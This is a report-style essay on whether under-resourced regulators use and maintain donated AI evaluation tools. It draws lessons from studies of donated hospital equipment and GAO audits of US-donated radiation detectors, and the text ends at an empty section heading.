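# Whether under-resourced regulators use and maintain the safety tools they are given

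## What it takes for a regulator to absorb and maintain a tool

Governments, AI developers and international bodies provide free tools for checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems to regulators, external auditors and the national AI institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. Many of these recipients have a legal or official oversight task but too few staff, skills or funds to carry it out fully. An *under-resourced regulator* is any body in that position, including an institute or auditor that cannot issue fines.

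Suppose a regulator has forty staff, two of whom can program, and a developer offers it a free package that tests whether chatbots give dangerous advice. Before the package can improve oversight, someone has to get it running on a machine that the regulator's security rules allow. Staff also have to get access to the chatbots, learn what the scores mean, find time to run the tests, and convince a colleague with legal powers that the results justify acting. A year later, the chatbots have changed, the package needs an update, and the person who installed it may have left.

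The tools vary a good deal. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets a tester compare models. Running a benchmark requires a *harness*, software that presents the tasks to the model, gives it tools such as a web browser, and records its answers. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute publishes free of charge, is software of this type. Automated auditing agents are AI models instructed to probe another model and report suspicious behaviour. An audit checklist may be just a written list of questions. Developers also give model access, meaning permission to query a model, sometimes before its release. They can withdraw this access at any time.

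### From delivery to valid use

A *transfer* means giving a tool, with or without training and money, to an organisation that did not build it. *Delivery* has happened once the recipient has the tool or can get it, so a public download link is enough. *Uptake* means the recipient has used the tool at least once in its official work, for instance in an inspection. *Absorption* means use has become routine, and the recipient's procedures, staff posts and budget provide for it. *Upkeep* is the continuing work and money that keep a tool working and its results valid. *Handover* is the date when the giver stops paying for the tool and supporting it.

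Success is hard to measure at handover. A regulator can appear to have fully absorbed a tool while the donor's engineers still answer emails and the donor's grant still pays for computing, even if the regulator could not run the tool alone for a month.

A regulator's adoption of a tool can fail at several points between delivery and lasting use. The table lists these points with a hypothetical pass rate for each.

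| Stage | What has to be true | Share that gets through | Tools left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The recipient has the tool or can get it | (start) | 100 |
| Installed | The tool runs on systems the recipient can use | 0.95 | 95 |
| Staffed | Somebody has both the skill and the hours to run it | 0.80 | 76 |
| Used in decisions | Results enter official work | 0.70 | 53 |
| Maintained after handover | The recipient keeps it running without the giver | 0.70 | 37 |
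| Updated or replaced | Results are still valid for today's systems | 0.80 | 30 |

The share of delivered tools still in valid use is the product of the five rates:

$$S = r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3 \times r_4 \times r_5 = 0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.30$$

Seven tools in ten drop out, even though the lowest of these rates is 70%. A donor who counts deliveries would report 100 successes, and a survey of recipients just before handover would find about 53 tools in use.

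The multiplication only works if each rate is a share of the tools that passed the previous stage. If a survey finds that 53% of *all* delivered tools feed into decisions, that figure already includes the losses at installation and staffing, so multiplying it by the rates for those stages would count the losses twice. When the rates are defined stage by stage, the formula holds whether or not success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. It very likely does, because a regulator with a strong technical team will tend to get through every stage, while one without such a team may fail at the second. Applying rates from keen early recipients to all other regulators is therefore risky.

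The same arithmetic shows roughly where effort would help most. Perfect installation would raise the number of tools in valid use from 30 to 31. Raising the rate of use in decisions from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring it to 38 without extra deliveries. Doubling deliveries at unchanged rates would leave 60 tools in valid use and 140 not.

The table makes the later stages look easier than they are in one respect, because it treats each as something a tool passes once, while upkeep is needed every year. If a tool has a 90% chance of surviving each year after handover, its chance of surviving five years is about 59% (0.9⁵). Any success rate for upkeep therefore needs a stated time period.

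### Why the recipient has to know something already

Whether a tool gets through the middle of the chain probably depends a good deal on what the recipient's staff knew before it arrived. The usual term for this, absorptive capacity, comes from research on companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. The definition also fits regulators fairly well, except that they apply the information to official decisions. More than 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited the idea in its first twenty years, according to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*.

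Drawing on the psychology of memory, Cohen and Levinthal argued that absorptive capacity is largely a matter of prior related knowledge. People store new information by linking it to concepts they already hold, so a person with few relevant concepts has little to link it to. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they better understood what the programming concepts meant. An official who is given an evaluation harness but has never worked with test data is in roughly the same position as the students who had never programmed.

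They argue that brief training in the relevant background does not fix this. They cite learning research in which practice on one kind of problem helped little with the next kind if the learner stopped before mastering the first. This is reason to doubt that a two-day workshop, the obvious training to bundle with a free tool, would be enough.

Hiring a single expert also helps less than one might hope. Cohen and Levinthal call the person who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues a gatekeeper. The colleagues still need enough background to understand the translation, so the organisation's ability to use outside knowledge depends on them as well as on the gatekeeper. The lawyer who signs an enforcement notice, for example, has to know what a benchmark score can and cannot support, at least well enough to defend the notice. Consultants face a related difficulty. Much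 of what makes technical knowledge useful inside an organisation is tacit knowledge of its routines and needs, which people pick up only by working there. Consultants may well be able to run a test, but fitting the result into a case file is harder for them.

Outside knowledge is harder to absorb when it is complex or poorly matched to the recipient's needs. The harder it is to absorb, the more the recipient's own prior research matters. Prior research makes no difference when anyone can follow the material without special expertise. If this holds for regulators, they would need much less expertise to absorb a plain checklist written around one legal duty than a general-purpose harness written for AI researchers, even when the harness is far more powerful.

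Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm in a fast-moving field may never catch up once it stops investing in its absorptive capacity, a condition they call lockout. Such a firm cannot recognise the signs of what it is missing, and catching up gets harder with each year of neglect. They add that backward firms can persist only where competition is weak enough to allow it. Regulators face hardly any competition, which suggests that a regulator could stay locked out for a very long time without any pressure to catch up. Nobody in this literature has tested that inference.

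This research applies only indirectly to public bodies. The psychology concerns individuals, and Cohen and Levinthal tested statistically whether companies' spending on research responds to their incentives to learn. They did not study what happens to donated tools within organisations. Absorptive capacity is a good explanation of why a tool might sit unused, but it provides no estimate of how often that happens.

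### What a free tool costs each year

Once a regulator knows how to use a tool, it needs money to keep the tool running. Development economists distinguish a project's upfront capital cost from its *recurrent cost*. *On the Care and Feeding of a Gift Horse* (Over, 1983) adopts the OECD's definition of recurrent costs as the goods and services, including local staff, needed to operate and maintain a project. For a software tool, that means staff, updates, computing and repairs.

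Peter Heller, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, put a number on the relation between the two. His *r-coefficient* is the recurrent spending that an asset requires each year, divided by what it cost to install:

$$r = \frac{\text{required recurrent cost per year}}{\text{initial cost}}$$

Adam and Bevan (2014) report in *Public Investment, Public Finance, and Growth* that Heller's estimates of annual running costs range from 1% to 72% of an asset's initial cost. Roads, power and other economic infrastructure are near the bottom of the range, and social infrastructure such as health and education is near the top. An asset that cost $1 million needs $20,000 a year at 2% and $720,000 a year at 72%. At the higher rate, total running costs exceed the purchase price in less than seventeen months.

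If a tool's recurrent costs each year are a fraction $r$ of its initial cost, then over $N$ years they make up $rN/(1+rN)$ of the owner's total spending on it, ignoring interest. Over five years, that share is 9% when $r$ is 2% and 78% when $r$ is 72%.

The developer of free software may have spent millions building it, but the recipient initially pays only for the staff time to install it. In an invented example, installation costs a regulator $2,000 in staff time, and one analyst plus computing then costs $120,000 a year. Here $r$ is 60, or 6,000%, and recurrent costs are 99.7% of the five-year total. The ratio grows without limit as the initial cost approaches zero, so it is not much use for free software. It is more useful to compare the yearly cost with the regulator's yearly budget. If this regulator has $300,000 a year for all its technical work, the tool takes 40% of it.

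Governments have a poor record of funding running costs. In *The underfinancing of recurrent development costs* (1979), quoted by Over, Heller blamed the low productivity of existing public investments across the developing world on "the failure of governments to provide adequately for their operation and maintenance". Thirty-five years later, Adam and Bevan described much the same problem. They wrote that governments cut running costs first when money is short, that donors and politicians prefer new projects, and that often one office decides on investment while another has to fund the upkeep. They cite a World Bank estimate that about 30% of a typical African country's infrastructure needs rehabilitation. Over thinks a recipient may even be right to underfund a project that was too ambitious from the start.

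Which kind of recurrent spending is missing makes a difference. Adam and Bevan separate operations from maintenance in their model. If $\gamma_p$ is the fraction of the proper operating budget that the government actually pays, the useful service from an installed asset $z^i$ is

$$z^e = \gamma_p z^i$$

so half the operating money yields half the service, and full service returns when the money does. Maintenance works through the rate at which the asset decays:

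$$\delta^i = \delta\,[1 + (1-\gamma_m)\beta]$$

where $\delta$ is the normal rate of decay, $\gamma_m$ is the fraction of proper maintenance paid for, and $\beta$ sets how much harm neglect does. They set $\delta$ at 5% a year and $\beta$ at 1, so that total neglect doubles the decay to 10%. With no new investment, 60% of the asset would remain after ten years of good maintenance and 35% after ten years of none. Restoring the maintenance budget slows the decay again but does not bring back what has gone. Adam and Bevan are candid that they knew of no quantitative evidence on these losses, and that the values are assumptions, in their view conservative ones.

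They also doubt that one input can replace another. A clinic with a full staff but too few medicines loses a larger share of its output than of its budget. Similarly, a regulator with computing credits but no analyst gets almost nothing from its harness.

The split between operations and maintenance fits software reasonably well. A test harness that sits idle because the regulator has no analyst to run it can start again when the regulator hires one. A benchmark that no longer suits current models is a maintenance problem, and fixing it requires someone to write new tests, not just an analyst to run the old ones. The problem can also be hard to spot because an outdated benchmark, unlike a broken machine, keeps producing scores.

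Free tools may also escape the questions a finance ministry would normally ask about running costs. Hood, Husband and Yu, in *Recurrent expenditure requirements of capital projects*, offer guidance on including future running costs in budget submissions, so that officials can weigh them when choosing projects. A download needs no budget submission, so quite possibly nobody estimates its running costs. Whether the yearly cost is a salary or a contract could also matter. Bogut (1988), in *Foreign Aid and Meeting Project-Related Recurrent Costs in Less Developed Countries*, a master's paper on West Africa, reports that governments there treat the civil service payroll and debt payments as commitments and pay for upkeep out of what is left. If that pattern holds, funding for a permanent post to run a tool would be safer than funding for a yearly computing or support contract.

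### Evidence from hospitals, borders and banks

Most AI oversight tools are only a few years old. Many have not yet been handed over, and the rest were handed over too recently to show much about what happens afterward. Hospitals, border agencies and financial supervisors have been receiving outside equipment and software for much longer, so researchers and auditors have had time to study the results. These transfers also share the features that matter most to whether a tool is used and maintained: the recipient has few staff, the giver eventually leaves, and the recipient has to pay the yearly costs.

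The comparison has limits. Hospital equipment breaks and needs spare parts, unlike software, so machine failure rates may overstate how hard it is to install and repair code. But AI models change far faster than the patients or cargo that a machine examines, so the last stage in the table is probably harder for AI tools. A nurse also has an immediate reason to want a working device, whereas a new test may bring an official only extra work and a dispute with a large company. That company may also have supplied the test, a conflict of interest that a hospital seldom has with the donor of its equipment.

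An unused copy of free software wastes almost no money, unlike an unused scanner, which takes up a large sum that could have bought something else. A low rate of use across thousands of downloads is therefore not a scandal in itself. It does harm when a legislature or the public takes a download as proof that somebody is testing the systems.

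## Donated hospital equipment

Hospital equipment is the best place to start because researchers have surveyed wards and recorded both working and non-working machines, so their results are shares of a known total. The comparison with regulators is limited, since regulators may need legal powers to use their tools and hospital staff don't need them to run equipment.

### How much equipment is out of service

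The largest count combines hospital inventories from sixteen countries and covers the years 1986 to 2010. The inventories list 112,040 pieces of medical equipment, and 42,925 of them, or 38.3%, were out of service. The share ran from 0.83% in Costa Rica to 47% in Venezuela. It varied less by type of machine, from 32% for anaesthesia machines to 47% for X-ray machines. (The original analysis gives 42,925 as the number of broken items in developing countries alone. Those countries held about 93% of the total, so their rate is probably nearer 41%.)

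Even 41% is well below other estimates from the time. The World Health Organization had put the share at 70% for sub-Saharan Africa, and some papers gave figures as high as 96%. None of the inventories supported a figure above half. However, hospitals reported on their own machines, and some may have left broken ones off the list, so the real share could be higher.

The inventories cover all medical equipment in the hospitals, whether bought or donated, but the result is now cited as a fact about donations. The National Academy of Medicine's *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries* states that "an estimated 40 percent of donated medical equipment" is out of service. Delchambre (2025), in the preprint *Internal Processes and Good Practices of Medical Equipment Donation Actors*, gives the figure as up to 38.3% of donated equipment. The mistake began in the original analysis, whose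 discussion switches from all equipment to donated equipment without any data that separate the two. A similar mistake may have been made with X-ray machines. Malkin and Teninty (2014), in *Medical imaging in the global public health*, write that nearly 50% of donated X-ray equipment is out of service, which is suspiciously close to the 47% for X-ray machines of any origin.

The share of donated equipment that is out of service can differ greatly from the share for all equipment. Suppose that donors supplied 80% of a country's equipment and that 38% of all its equipment is out of service. If all the equipment the hospitals bought themselves works, 48% of the donated equipment is out of service. If none of the bought equipment works, the share is 23%. The overall figure is therefore not enough to determine whether donated equipment is out of service more or less often than bought equipment.

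The inventory reports listed three main causes of equipment being out of service: lack of training, poor management, and weak infrastructure. Poor management included staff never reporting faults and administrators buying machines without technical advice. The reports did not record how many machines each cause affected.

Woldeyohanins, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *The availability and functionality of medical equipment*, surveyed eight specialised hospitals in Ethiopia's Amhara region in June 2023. Of 2,259 items, 572 (25.3%) did not work, and the share ranged from 13% to 43% between hospitals. Lack of spare parts and accessories accounted for 51% of the failures and difficulty installing the equipment for 17%. These hospitals are among the best equipped in the region, and the older inventories cover a much wider range, so the lower overall rate than in those inventories does not show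 that conditions have improved since 2010.

### Donated, bought and loaned machines

Between 2010 and 2012, Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin recorded whether each of 3,421 items in 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia had been donated, bought or loaned (*Problems with systems of medical equipment provision*, 2018). In the first year after arrival, donated machines were significantly more likely to be out of service than bought and loaned ones combined. The researchers suggest this is because hospitals look more carefully at a machine before buying or borrowing it than before accepting it as a donation. But five to six years after arrival, bought machines were more likely than donated ones to be out of service. Loaned machines did best overall.

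The reversal is harder to interpret than the first-year result because the survey was done at a single point in time and did not follow the same machines as they aged. Hospitals may have thrown out the donated machines that never worked, which would leave only the sturdy ones to count in year five.

Donations after a disaster probably do worse than most. *Medical equipment donations in Haiti* (Dzwonczyk and Riha, 2012) examined what hospitals there had received. According to Scientific American's *Medical Equipment Donated to Developing Nations Usually Ends Up on the Junk Heap*, only 30% of 115 items donated to seven hospitals after the 2010 earthquake were working and 14% were beyond repair, so more than half were not working but repairable. Some of the incubators could not have worked because they needed a higher voltage than Haiti's standard supply.

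Other donated machines work but go unused. *A framework for the management of donated medical devices*, based on interviews with hospital staff in Ghana, quotes a laboratory technician whose hospital owned a chemistry analyser with more capacity than the one in use. The technician said it stood idle because nobody knew how to operate it. Some of the hospital's other devices had been in storage for more than five years.

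*The effect of eye health system strengthening on the productivity of services* covers a programme in seven Kenyan counties, where evaluators examined 53 expensive machines after an average of 14 months in operation. They found 50 fully operational and 49 in routine use, and judged only one, a laser, to be underused for lack of training. Fourteen months is a short time in the life of such a machine, but long enough to show that the Kenyan clinics avoided the first-year failures that Emmerling and colleagues found elsewhere.

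### How much of it could be repaired

A lot of out-of-service hospital equipment needs only simple repairs. Between 2003 and 2008, about a hundred volunteer engineers, technicians and engineering students tried to repair 2,529 medical devices in 60 poorly funded hospitals in eleven countries. Each had a basic toolkit, internet access, remote advice from experts and at most $50 for parts, which they had to buy locally. They got 1,821 devices (72%) back into service, counting a repair only if hospital staff then used the machine.

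For 1,704 of these repairs, the notes were good enough to show what the volunteer had needed to know. In the largest group, 25%, the machine worked and someone just had to install it or show the staff how to use it. Another 14% involved a power supply problem, such as a blown fuse, a dead battery or the wrong plug.

Two-thirds of the documented repairs (1,132) required only skills from a list of 107, each of which takes an hour or two to teach. The whole list would take about five weeks of classes. The researchers who analysed the repairs concluded that an assistant with this training and some support could fix 66% of a hospital's out-of-service equipment. That figure is too high because it is a share of successful repairs only. The share of all the devices the volunteers tried to fix is 45%, or about 48% if the undocumented repairs were similar. The volunteers were also already familiar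 with tools and medical equipment, which a new trainee might not be.

Local technicians in the three-country survey, by contrast, named access to spare parts, accessories and consumables as the largest barrier to repair, and the Amhara figures support this. Part of the disagreement comes from the volunteers' sample, which left out machines that lacked only a consumable the staff could not obtain locally. Hospitals with technicians have also probably fixed many of the fuse and plug faults already, so the machines still waiting are the ones that need parts.

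### What a trained technician changes

Engineering World Health, an organisation that trains hospital technicians, and Duke University turned the volunteers' findings into a course. *Evaluation of the impact of a new biomedical equipment technician curriculum* (Malkin and Perry, 2012) compares Rwandan hospitals with and without a graduate of the course. *Biomedical equipment technician capacity building using a unique evidence-based curriculum improves healthcare* (Malkin and Whittle, 2014) repeats the comparison after technicians had completed a year of training. *Capacity building for medical equipment technicians improves healthcare* (Whittle and Malkin, 2014) evaluates the programme in Honduras partway through, and *A sustainability evaluation of a biomedical technician training program in Honduras* (Emmerling, Sholar and Malkin, 2018) evaluates it after outside funding had ended. Nepal's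 government has its own 48-week course. *Effect of deploying biomedical equipment technician on the functionality of medical equipment* (Thapa, Yih and colleagues, 2022) reports on checks of 2,189 items in 22 rural hospitals there.

| Evaluation | Country | Equipment out of service | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malkin and Perry | Rwanda | 14.8% without a trained technician, 9.6% with one | 35% |
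| Malkin and Whittle | Rwanda | 17.8% without, 10.2% with | 43% |
| Whittle and Malkin | Honduras | Lower in hospitals taking part (12 hospitals studied) | 30% |
| Emmerling and colleagues | Honduras | Lower than in control hospitals, one year after funding ended | 35% |
| Thapa and colleagues | Nepal | 14% without, 7% with | 50% |

The results agree closely, but none of these evaluations assigned technicians to hospitals at random, so better-run hospitals may have been more likely to get one. Robert Malkin, a Duke professor who worked with Engineering World Health, is also an author of all four evaluations of the course. In Nepal, 64% of the hospitals with a technician had at least some spare parts, against 9% of those without, and the hospitals with a technician usually had an assistant technician as well. The technicians may be the reason these hospitals had parts, or hospitals that took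 maintenance seriously may have been more likely to have both. A real effect seems likely, but halving the amount of broken equipment is probably an optimistic estimate.

The Honduras evaluation matters most for what it shows about the programme after handover. A public training institute agreed to take over the programme and run it locally. Duke Global Health Institute's *Biomedical Equipment Training Program Adopted by Honduran Educators* describes plans for a separate department with three full-time teachers and its own laboratories. A year after outside funding ended, hospitals with technicians who had finished their training two years earlier still had 35% less equipment out of service than similar hospitals without them. The institute already taught technical trades, so the programme did not need a new organisation to survive.

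Nepal had training for technicians, but the government had approved technician posts only for hospitals with 50 beds, and most of the hospitals surveyed had 15. External partners paid for many of the technicians who worked in the smaller hospitals. Hospitals without a technician depended on central teams that visited about twice a year. Staff at one hospital had reported a faulty X-ray machine and been told that help would arrive within two or three days, but they were still waiting five months later.

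Cost may not be the real obstacle to creating technician posts. Global Health Partnerships' *Final Report ME Uptime Project* (2018) estimates that Zambia would need about 250 technicians to cover all its government hospitals, and that the investment would quickly pay for itself because machines would last longer and stand idle less. The estimate extrapolates from a financial model, and Zambia had not tried such staffing nationally.

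Training the people who use the machines also seems to help, though the evidence is weaker. Oshabaheebwa, Namuli and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing skills to promote the utilization of medical laboratory equipment*, followed 202 items in Uganda's blood banks through 2018, while a British charity trained and mentored staff on 160 of them. The share of those 160 that was working and in use rose from 60% to 74%. Among the other 42 it rose from 48% to 55%, a gain of three machines. The final shares of 74% and 55% differ by much less than the paper's description of the first group as "three times more likely" to be working and in use suggests, because that figure is an odds ratio. The charity was still there when the study ended, so the study doesn't show whether the gains would last without it.

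Giving a repair workshop more tools is easier than giving it more staff. NEST360, a consortium that works with health ministries in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania, supplied hospitals with devices for newborn care and supported their repair workshops. Wainaina, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening biomedical engineering systems in sub-Saharan Africa*, scored these workshops on 186 items, at 53 hospitals in 2020–2021 and 63 in 2023. The median score rose from 14% to 62% for tools, from about 2% to 15% for spare parts, and only from 58% to 63% for staffing.

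The overall workshop score was a poor guide to whether the machines worked. In the first round, hospitals with higher workshop scores had somewhat more working devices (a correlation of 0.32). By 2023 the correlation was −0.10, not statistically different from zero. Perhaps extra tools make little difference once every workshop has the basic ones, or perhaps the checklist gave a screwdriver the same weight as a technician. Wainaina and colleagues treat their own explanations as exploratory. A donor who wants to know whether equipment works has to check the equipment itself.

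### Which causes apply to software

Software needs no spare parts or matching voltage, and a developer can send a fix for an incompatibility to every recipient at once. The Amhara figures give a rough idea of how much difference this makes. If each broken machine there had a single cause, leaving out those that lacked parts or accessories would reduce the share out of service from 25% to about 12%.

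Consumables are a less clear case. A regulator that can't pay for computing or has lost access to a model is in much the same position as a laboratory that has run out of reagents.

Installation and training problems apply almost unchanged to regulators' software. They accounted for a quarter of the documented repairs, all on machines that had nothing wrong with them. The Ghanaian analyser's situation is particularly similar to that of a powerful test harness in an office where nobody knows how to run it. Missing manuals matter for software too, and so does having someone on the staff. A regulator that relies on an outside contractor may wait for help, as the Nepalese hospitals did, and one that trains an analyst without creating a permanent post may lose the analyst when the project money ends.

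The hospital counts mostly measure whether a machine works, not whether anyone uses it. The Ugandan study measured both. At the end of the year, 9 of the 42 machines outside the training programme were in good working order but not in use, up from 6 at the start. A survey that covered only whether the equipment worked would have counted all nine as successes. The share of tools that work but go unused could well be much larger for software, which rarely breaks visibly.

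## Radiation detectors and register software

Audits of donated radiation detectors include some figures on use, which most of the hospital surveys lack. The customs and border agencies that receive the detectors are also more like regulators than hospitals are, because they have legal powers, written procedures and a budget they must defend to a ministry.

The United States has given detectors to foreign customs and border agencies since the mid-1990s, at first to catch nuclear and other radioactive material smuggled out of the former Soviet Union. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined these gifts in 2002, 2006, 2012 and 2016.

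Standard radiation screening has two steps. A truck, train or traveller first passes a portal monitor, a fixed detector that sounds an alarm when it picks up radiation. An officer may then do a second scan, often with a handheld detector, to find the source and identify the material. The portal monitor runs with little help once it has power, but the second scan takes an officer's time, and harmless goods such as ceramic tiles also set off alarms. A port can therefore have working monitors and still do very little checking if officers rarely do the second scan.

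### Equipment in storage

Between 1992 and 2001, six US agencies spent $86 million helping about 30 countries to stop nuclear smuggling. Some of the equipment they bought stayed in US hands for months or years. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002), portal monitors for Lithuania spent about two years in the basement of the US embassy because the State Department and the Lithuanian border organisation disagreed about whether a $12,600 power supply was needed. Protective suits and small belt-worn detectors for Estonia, worth about $80,000, sat in an embassy garage for seven months while officials finalised an agreement to release them. Neither delay had anything to do with the recipient's skills.

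Other equipment arrived and then stood idle. One former Soviet country never installed, or could not operate, about half of the pedestrian monitors it received, and its officials said they had been given more than they could use. Bulgaria had a monitor on a road that was not due to open for another year and a half. Another country received X-ray vans with built-in detectors, at a total cost of about $900,000, but could use them only nine months a year because they did not work in the cold. In yet another country, a van was in a shipping crate at customs headquarters.

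In January 2002 a US Defense Department official listed the reasons that recipients had given for leaving equipment unused:

- it was too difficult to use
- nobody had the training
- it would get broken
- it could injure people
- repairs were too difficult
- there was no money for new batteries
- nobody knew where or how to send it for repair

Of these reasons, only the batteries directly involve money. Most of the others concern what the staff knew, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument about prior knowledge, but the official did not say how often he had heard each one. In one Eastern European country, a customs official said his colleagues had stopped using their portal monitors because the machines gave off too much radiation, although portal monitors detect radiation and do not emit any.

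The Defense Department official also reported that some recipients used their expensive equipment only when a US delegation was visiting. Announced visits, including those by GAO's auditors, can therefore overstate how often equipment is used.

US officials described their agencies' approach as "drop and run". A State Department official told GAO that recipients had always been responsible for reporting breakdowns. Recipients did not report them systematically, and some machines stayed broken for a long time.

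The Department of Energy did better in Russia, where it paid for 70 portal monitors at eight sites. Staff from the department's laboratories tested the equipment at each site before accepting it and returned to check and recalibrate it. By the department's count, the monitors had detected radioactive material more than 275 times, including contaminated scrap metal. The follow-up visits probably helped, but Russia was also an unusually capable recipient. It manufactured the monitors itself, and the United States had paid for only about 15% of its 300.

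### Handheld detectors that nobody maintained

By the end of 2005, three US departments had spent $178 million on detectors and training for 36 countries, through seven separate programmes. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006) shows that this division of work left some equipment without maintenance. In 2002 the State Department and the Department of Energy agreed that Energy would maintain most of the equipment other agencies had given away. The agreement covered portal monitors and X-ray vans but not handheld detectors. State had given away about 1,000 handheld detectors and did not maintain them either.

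At a border site in Georgia, the auditors watched guards do second scans with a handheld detector that nobody had calibrated since 1997. The manufacturer said it needed recalibration every year, so it had missed about eight. Nobody could be sure that its readings were right, but the donation was a success by most measures, because the guards had the detector, knew how to switch it on, and used it in their official work. A survey of equipment in use would have counted it. Of the cases in these audits, this one is the most similar to an outdated benchmark that keeps producing scores.

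Energy officials said that their contractor could service the handheld detectors on the trips it already made to service portal monitors, so the work would have added little to travel costs. They needed extra money for labour, spare parts and replacements.

Nobody could say how many of the donated detectors still worked, because the US government had no master list of what it had given. The hospital researchers could calculate the share of machines that were broken, because they had an inventory. The three departments had supplied more than 7,000 handheld devices, and 17 countries had received them from more than one department. Each programme kept its own list and did not regularly share it, although GAO had recommended a joint list in 2002. State Department advisors stationed in more than 20 countries were also supposed to keep a record of all US-supplied border equipment. Of nine advisors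 the auditors interviewed, five did not know this was part of their job. Four had no up-to-date information on the equipment in their countries, which had received about 1,000 handheld devices between them.

Politics also interrupted maintenance. US restrictions on aid to Belarus stopped the Department of Energy from servicing 38 portal monitors and almost 200 handheld devices there, and their condition was unknown. Turkey's government asked the department to stop maintaining 41 monitors and more than 150 handheld devices. Turkish staff may have maintained them well, but the audit has no information on this.

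The agencies had also disagreed about what to give. The State Department had bought simpler, less sensitive monitors, partly because they were cheaper and partly because it thought many countries would struggle to maintain more advanced ones. The Department of Energy wanted every monitor to meet a minimum standard. Replacing a simple monitor with a similar one usually cost less than $5,000 plus installation, while a complete modern site, with communications and training, could cost up to $1 million.

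State's reasoning sounds sensible for a recipient with few technicians, and it also supports giving a small regulator a checklist instead of a test harness. A simpler tool may need less upkeep, but the simple monitors still needed maintenance they did not get. When the Department of Energy took over their maintenance, it found that much of the equipment was damaged and needed major repairs or replacement. In late 2005 it found that failures at many of these sites still went unattended, often for months.

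### Megaports

The Megaports Initiative had most of the support that the early donations lacked. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, started it in 2003 and installed radiation detectors at foreign seaports so that local officers could scan shipping containers, whatever their destination. NNSA had spent about $850 million by the end of 2011 and had finished work at 42 of the 100 planned ports by August 2012.

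NNSA trained more than 2,500 foreign officials, tested the equipment on site, and paid for maintenance and technical support for about three years. It then handed the equipment over to the partner country, which took on all the costs. A help desk stayed open after that, and a US laboratory checked data from most of the ports every month for signs of faulty equipment. If training and a few years of support were enough to keep transferred equipment in use, these ports should have been making full use of their detectors.

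GAO's auditors visited eight of the ports, in Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Panama and Spain, for GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012). They did not choose a representative sample, and they warn that their observations cannot be generalised to other ports. At seven of the eight, officers made only limited use of the donated equipment for second scans. The most specific findings are these:

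| Place | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A country the auditors visited in January 2012 | On the day before the visit, officers sent 1 of 17 containers that had set off an alarm for a second scan | 6% |
| A port in another country | Officers did 2 to 3 second scans a day, out of about 200 alarms | 1% to 1.5% |
| Panama's four Megaports | Officers scanned a small part of the container traffic at all | Under 1% |
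| A Caribbean country | Alarms sounded for between several hours and a week before anyone responded | Not measured |

Officers in both countries did second scans selectively, so the low figures are less of a concern than they appear. They compared each alarm with the container's shipping documents and let the container go if the declared cargo explained the radiation. NNSA encouraged as many second scans as possible but accepted that checking every alarm was impractical, and it trained its partners to set priorities in roughly this way. The United States, the donor, had a stricter rule at home, where officers had to do a second scan on every container that set off an alarm.

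One device for second scans, a large drive-through detector, cost about $600,000 on average. Officers at the port with 200 alarms a day used theirs two or three times a day.

Panama's figure is harder to justify. Its customs officials supported the programme and told the auditors that a nuclear or radiological incident at the canal would cause worldwide economic chaos. But private companies run the terminals, and at two of the four ports they refused to allow more scanning because they saw no economic benefit in it. About 85% of the containers passing through the canal are in transit from one ship to another, and it is difficult to place a fixed monitor where they all pass. NNSA wanted to add a mobile scanner at one port, but the terminal operator had not agreed because it was worried about delays.

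Ports have an incentive to skip second scans because they compete on speed and each scan takes a truck out of the queue. The port bears the delays every day, while the benefit of stopping a smuggled weapon goes mostly to people elsewhere. Fear of delays had already made some governments reluctant to join when GAO first audited the programme in 2005. Training officers does not change this incentive. In Panama, even the customs agency's support was not enough, because the equipment could be used only with the cooperation of the companies whose cargo it would slow down. A regulator that needs an AI developer's permission to test the developer's model is in a similar position.

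In one country, alarms from the Megaports radiation detectors went unanswered because there were too few staff. US customs officials from a different programme worked in the room next to the local officers who ran the equipment. They heard alarms go on for hours, and sometimes for a week, and eventually phoned the local customs office because the noise annoyed them. They did not know whether anyone had ever inspected the containers. The country later hired a new lead officer and more staff. Officials in all five countries the auditors visited reported trouble recruiting, keeping or paying the people who ran the equipment.

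NNSA also had equipment that it could not place. It had acquired 44 of the drive-through detectors, including 32 from another US department that had cancelled its own programme, and 28 of the 44 were in storage. Storing unused equipment cost about $1.3 million a year. NNSA had also paid about $18 million for four vehicles that scan stacked containers. One was meant for a port in Taiwan that then changed its layout, and another for a US department that decided against it. According to the online edition of GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, which tracks the response to each recommendation, NNSA eventually took those two apart for spare parts.

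### Counting installations

NNSA judged the Megaports Initiative by how many ports had received equipment and how many of those ports were in countries that had shared the cost.

Ports stayed in the first count regardless of what happened there later. The 42 "operational" ports included Southampton in England, where NNSA had decommissioned the equipment in 2010, and the four in Panama, which were scanning almost nothing. Those five made up 12% of the total, and GAO found them without looking closely at most of the others. NNSA did not follow up systematically after handover, so it had no figure of its own for how many ports still used the equipment.

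The cost-sharing figure at least had a rationale, since NNSA believed that countries feel more ownership of the programme when they pay part of the installation cost. Eight countries had contributed an estimated $44 million at 15 ports, though nobody had audited the estimates. Panama, where officers scanned so little, had contributed only about $73,000, which fits this theory. The Netherlands is a counterexample, because it later bought many more monitors with its own money despite having no formal cost-sharing arrangement on NNSA's list.

 

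Poor measurement probably also cost the programme money. The White House proposed cutting the Megaports budget by 85% for 2013, from $132.7 million to $19.6 million, and its budget staff cited the lack of performance measures as one reason. NNSA suspended negotiations with 17 countries and paid for some maintenance contracts up to three years ahead to keep promises it had already made. Officials in Panama and the Dominican Republic were worried about paying for the equipment themselves, and one global terminal operator was already looking into the cost of removing it.

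### What the detectors found

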